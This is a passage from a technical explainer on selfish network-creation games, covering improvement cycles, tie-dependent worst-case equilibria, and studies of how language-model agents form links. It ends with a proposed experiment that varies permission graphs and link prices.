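- **Agent 1 buys its link back.** X's move left agent 1 16 steps from the end of the chain. The link cuts this to 12 and costs 3, so agent 1 gains 1.

The network is now the same as at the start, except that X is linked to agent 4 instead of agent 1. Agent 4 then drops its link to agent 5, and the same three moves follow. After ten rounds, X is linked to agent 1 again.

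Kawald and Lenzner (2012), in *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, noted that some moves in this cycle are not the agent's best option, and constructed cycles in which every move is. They also showed that a ban can make matters worse. In one sum-distance example, agents may only move the links they own to new partners, and only one link is banned. At each step, only one agent can improve its position, and in only one way, so the moves repeat forever even if some other network is stable.

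Such cycles seem to be rare. Kawald and Lenzner simulated this link-moving game from random starting networks, with 10,000 runs for each setting. Every run of the sum-distance version settled within 5n moves, and millions of trials produced no cycle. However, these simulations allowed every link, so they are weaker evidence for restricted systems. An operator who runs step 4 should record every network visited so the program can detect a repeat and try a different order of moves.

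Pooled payment avoids the problem because every change lowers the group's total cost in the single-link bidding that Demaine and colleagues describe. In the six-agent example, closing a loop in any line costs 6 and saves the group at least 12 steps. Bidding therefore eliminates every line and stops at a network that costs 92 or less.

### Worst cases that depend on a tie

In the six-agent example, the line is stable at α = 6 only because agents 1 and 6 neither gain nor lose by linking to each other and closing the ring. If a link costs $29 instead of $30, they close it. The worst stable network is then the tree with branches of one, two and two agents, and the highest monthly bill for a stable network falls from $500 to $455. Schlegel's equilibria at α = 1 also depend on this kind of indifference.

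Recent work on congestion games suggests that this may be common among worst cases. In an atomic congestion game, a fixed number of agents choose among resources, such as roads, that become worse to use as more agents use them. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that when such a game reaches the highest price of anarchy possible for its class, every agent in the worst equilibrium is indifferent between its current choice and its choice in the optimal outcome.

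Hill and colleagues also define a stability margin. Suppose each agent in turn, acting alone, switched to its part in the optimal outcome. The margin is the sum of the extra costs the agents would bear, divided by the total cost at equilibrium. Their upper limits on the price of anarchy, calculated with and without tolls, fall as this margin grows. They conclude that the very worst equilibria arise only when costs are finely tuned, and that agents could escape them by choosing at random between equally good options.

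Their theorem does not cover link-building games, where some inefficient equilibria involve no ties between an agent's options. *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (2017) describes a network of 50 agents with seven links each, in which no two agents are more than two steps apart. For any α between 1 and 26/3, an agent that changes its links ends up strictly worse off. The loss is small, though. At α = 6, this network costs 5,600, about 10% more than a star.

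With restrictions, much larger losses can persist despite small changes in the link price. In the ring of 100 agents with shortcuts, a gateway would pay 250 for a shortcut that saves it only 188, so a small subsidy would not change its choice, and the agents lose a factor of 2.8. An operator can test any stable network found in step 4 by repeating the calculation with the link price 10% higher and 10% lower. A network that stops being stable at either price is a less likely outcome than one that remains stable at both.

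### How language models choose links

The procedure assumes that agents build a link only if it lowers their own cost. Two experiments with language models are relevant, though neither tests this assumption directly.

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), agents formed networks while answering questions or debating. The software repeatedly paired up agents across 100 steps. One agent in each pair wrote a message arguing for a connection, and the other decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to devote to it.

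Agents running a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4.1 mini, usually became more influential. But an agent's role could matter more than its model. Agents instructed to explain answers generally gained more influence than agents instructed to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

A selfish player in a link-building game would consider only how many steps a link saves. These agents also responded to persuasion and to their assigned roles, so they may build links that the model does not predict. But they never had to decide whether a link was worth the investment, because the software rescaled their investments to the same total at every step. The software also selected the more prominent type of agent more often, so some of the concentration came from the experiment's design.

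The results also point to a harm that the game leaves out. A network with a few hubs has short distances, so it is efficient in the game no matter which agents are the hubs. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that false claims spread to more of the network over five rounds of communication when the less reliable agents were the prominent ones. When the prominent agents were reliable, correct answers spread instead.

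Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, did charge for links. In their main game, agents first choose partners and then decide how much effort to invest. If agents i and j invest xᵢ and xⱼ, a link between them changes agent i's payoff by

δ·xᵢ·xⱼ − c,

where c is the cost of the link and δ measures how much the partners benefit from each other's effort. A selfish agent should therefore want the link only if this amount is positive. Distance plays no part, since an agent gains nothing from its partners' partners.

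The researchers tested nine models, with three simulations of each game. In a version with unequal agents and limited effort, DeepSeek-V3 agents chose effort levels within 1% of what was individually best given the links that had formed. Yet the group earned 1% of the highest possible total payoff, and no model's group earned more than 3.3%. Agents that choose their effort selfishly also fall short of the group's best outcome, so these low payoffs do not show that the links were bad.

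In a second game, agents formed groups and contributed to a common fund. OpenAI's o3 reached 88% of the best possible total payoff, even though its contributions were far from the individual optimum. So models can be close to selfish best responses in one game and far from them in another. Some small models broke the rules by submitting five numbers in a game with six agents. All these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

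An operator can check the assumption from logs by calculating, for each decision about a link, how much the agent's best available change would have saved it. If agents regularly ignore links worth more to them than the price, or keep links worth less, best responses are the wrong rule for step 4. Simulating the agents' observed behaviour would then give a better estimate.

### An experiment that varies permissions and prices

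To find out whether restrictions make language-model agents less efficient, an experiment would have to give the same agents the same tasks under several permission graphs and link prices. Each study described so far covers part of this design. The study by He and colleagues compared eight networks but fixed the links. Zhang and Krishnamurthy let agents influence their connections but set no price. Zhang and colleagues set a price but let any two agents link.

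A suitable experiment could use 20 agents and three permission graphs:

- **Every link:** all 190 pairs may link.
- **Ring with shortcuts:** each agent may link to its two neighbours, and every fourth agent is a gateway that may also link to the next gateway. This permits 25 links.
- **Hub:** one agent may link to all the others, and six other pairs may also link. This also permits 25 links, so comparing it with the ring separates the arrangement of permissions from their number.

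Every agent would need information from every other agent, and the agents at both ends of a route would lose points for each relay along it. An agent that opened a link would lose as many points as for 6 relays in some runs and 30 in others. Each agent would see its own score and the current network, and could change its links between rounds. A run would end when no agent had changed a link for several rounds, or after a fixed limit.

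The starting network matters as much as the rules. On the first two graphs, half the runs should start from the full ring of 20 links without shortcuts, and half from a cheap permitted network. The theory makes clear predictions for the runs that start from the ring:

| Link price | Ring with shortcuts | Every link |
|---|---|---|
| α = 6 | Gateways buy shortcuts, because one saves its buyer 23 steps | Agents build links across the ring |
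| α = 30 | Nobody changes anything | Agents build links across the ring, because one saves its buyer 41 steps |

If nobody changes anything at α = 30, the agents keep a network that costs 2,600. A permitted network with all five shortcuts costs 1,820, and an unrestricted star costs 1,292. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 1.43, and the worst outcome costs at least 2.0 times as much as the star.

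The same condition can distinguish selfish agents from cooperative ones. At α = 30, buying a shortcut leaves the buyer 7 worse off but saves the group 216 steps. If gateways buy it anyway, they are not behaving selfishly. Scoring some groups on their total cost rather than their individual costs would show how much of the difference comes from incentives and how much from agents failing to notice good links.

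The experiment would take 240 runs with 20 groups for each combination of graph, price and starting network, and two starting networks for the hub graph too. Using both ways of scoring would bring the total to 480. For each run, the researchers should record the final network's cost, both factors of the loss and the share of link decisions that were best responses. They should also measure how well the agents completed their tasks, because agents may still pass on bad information in a network with a low cost in steps.
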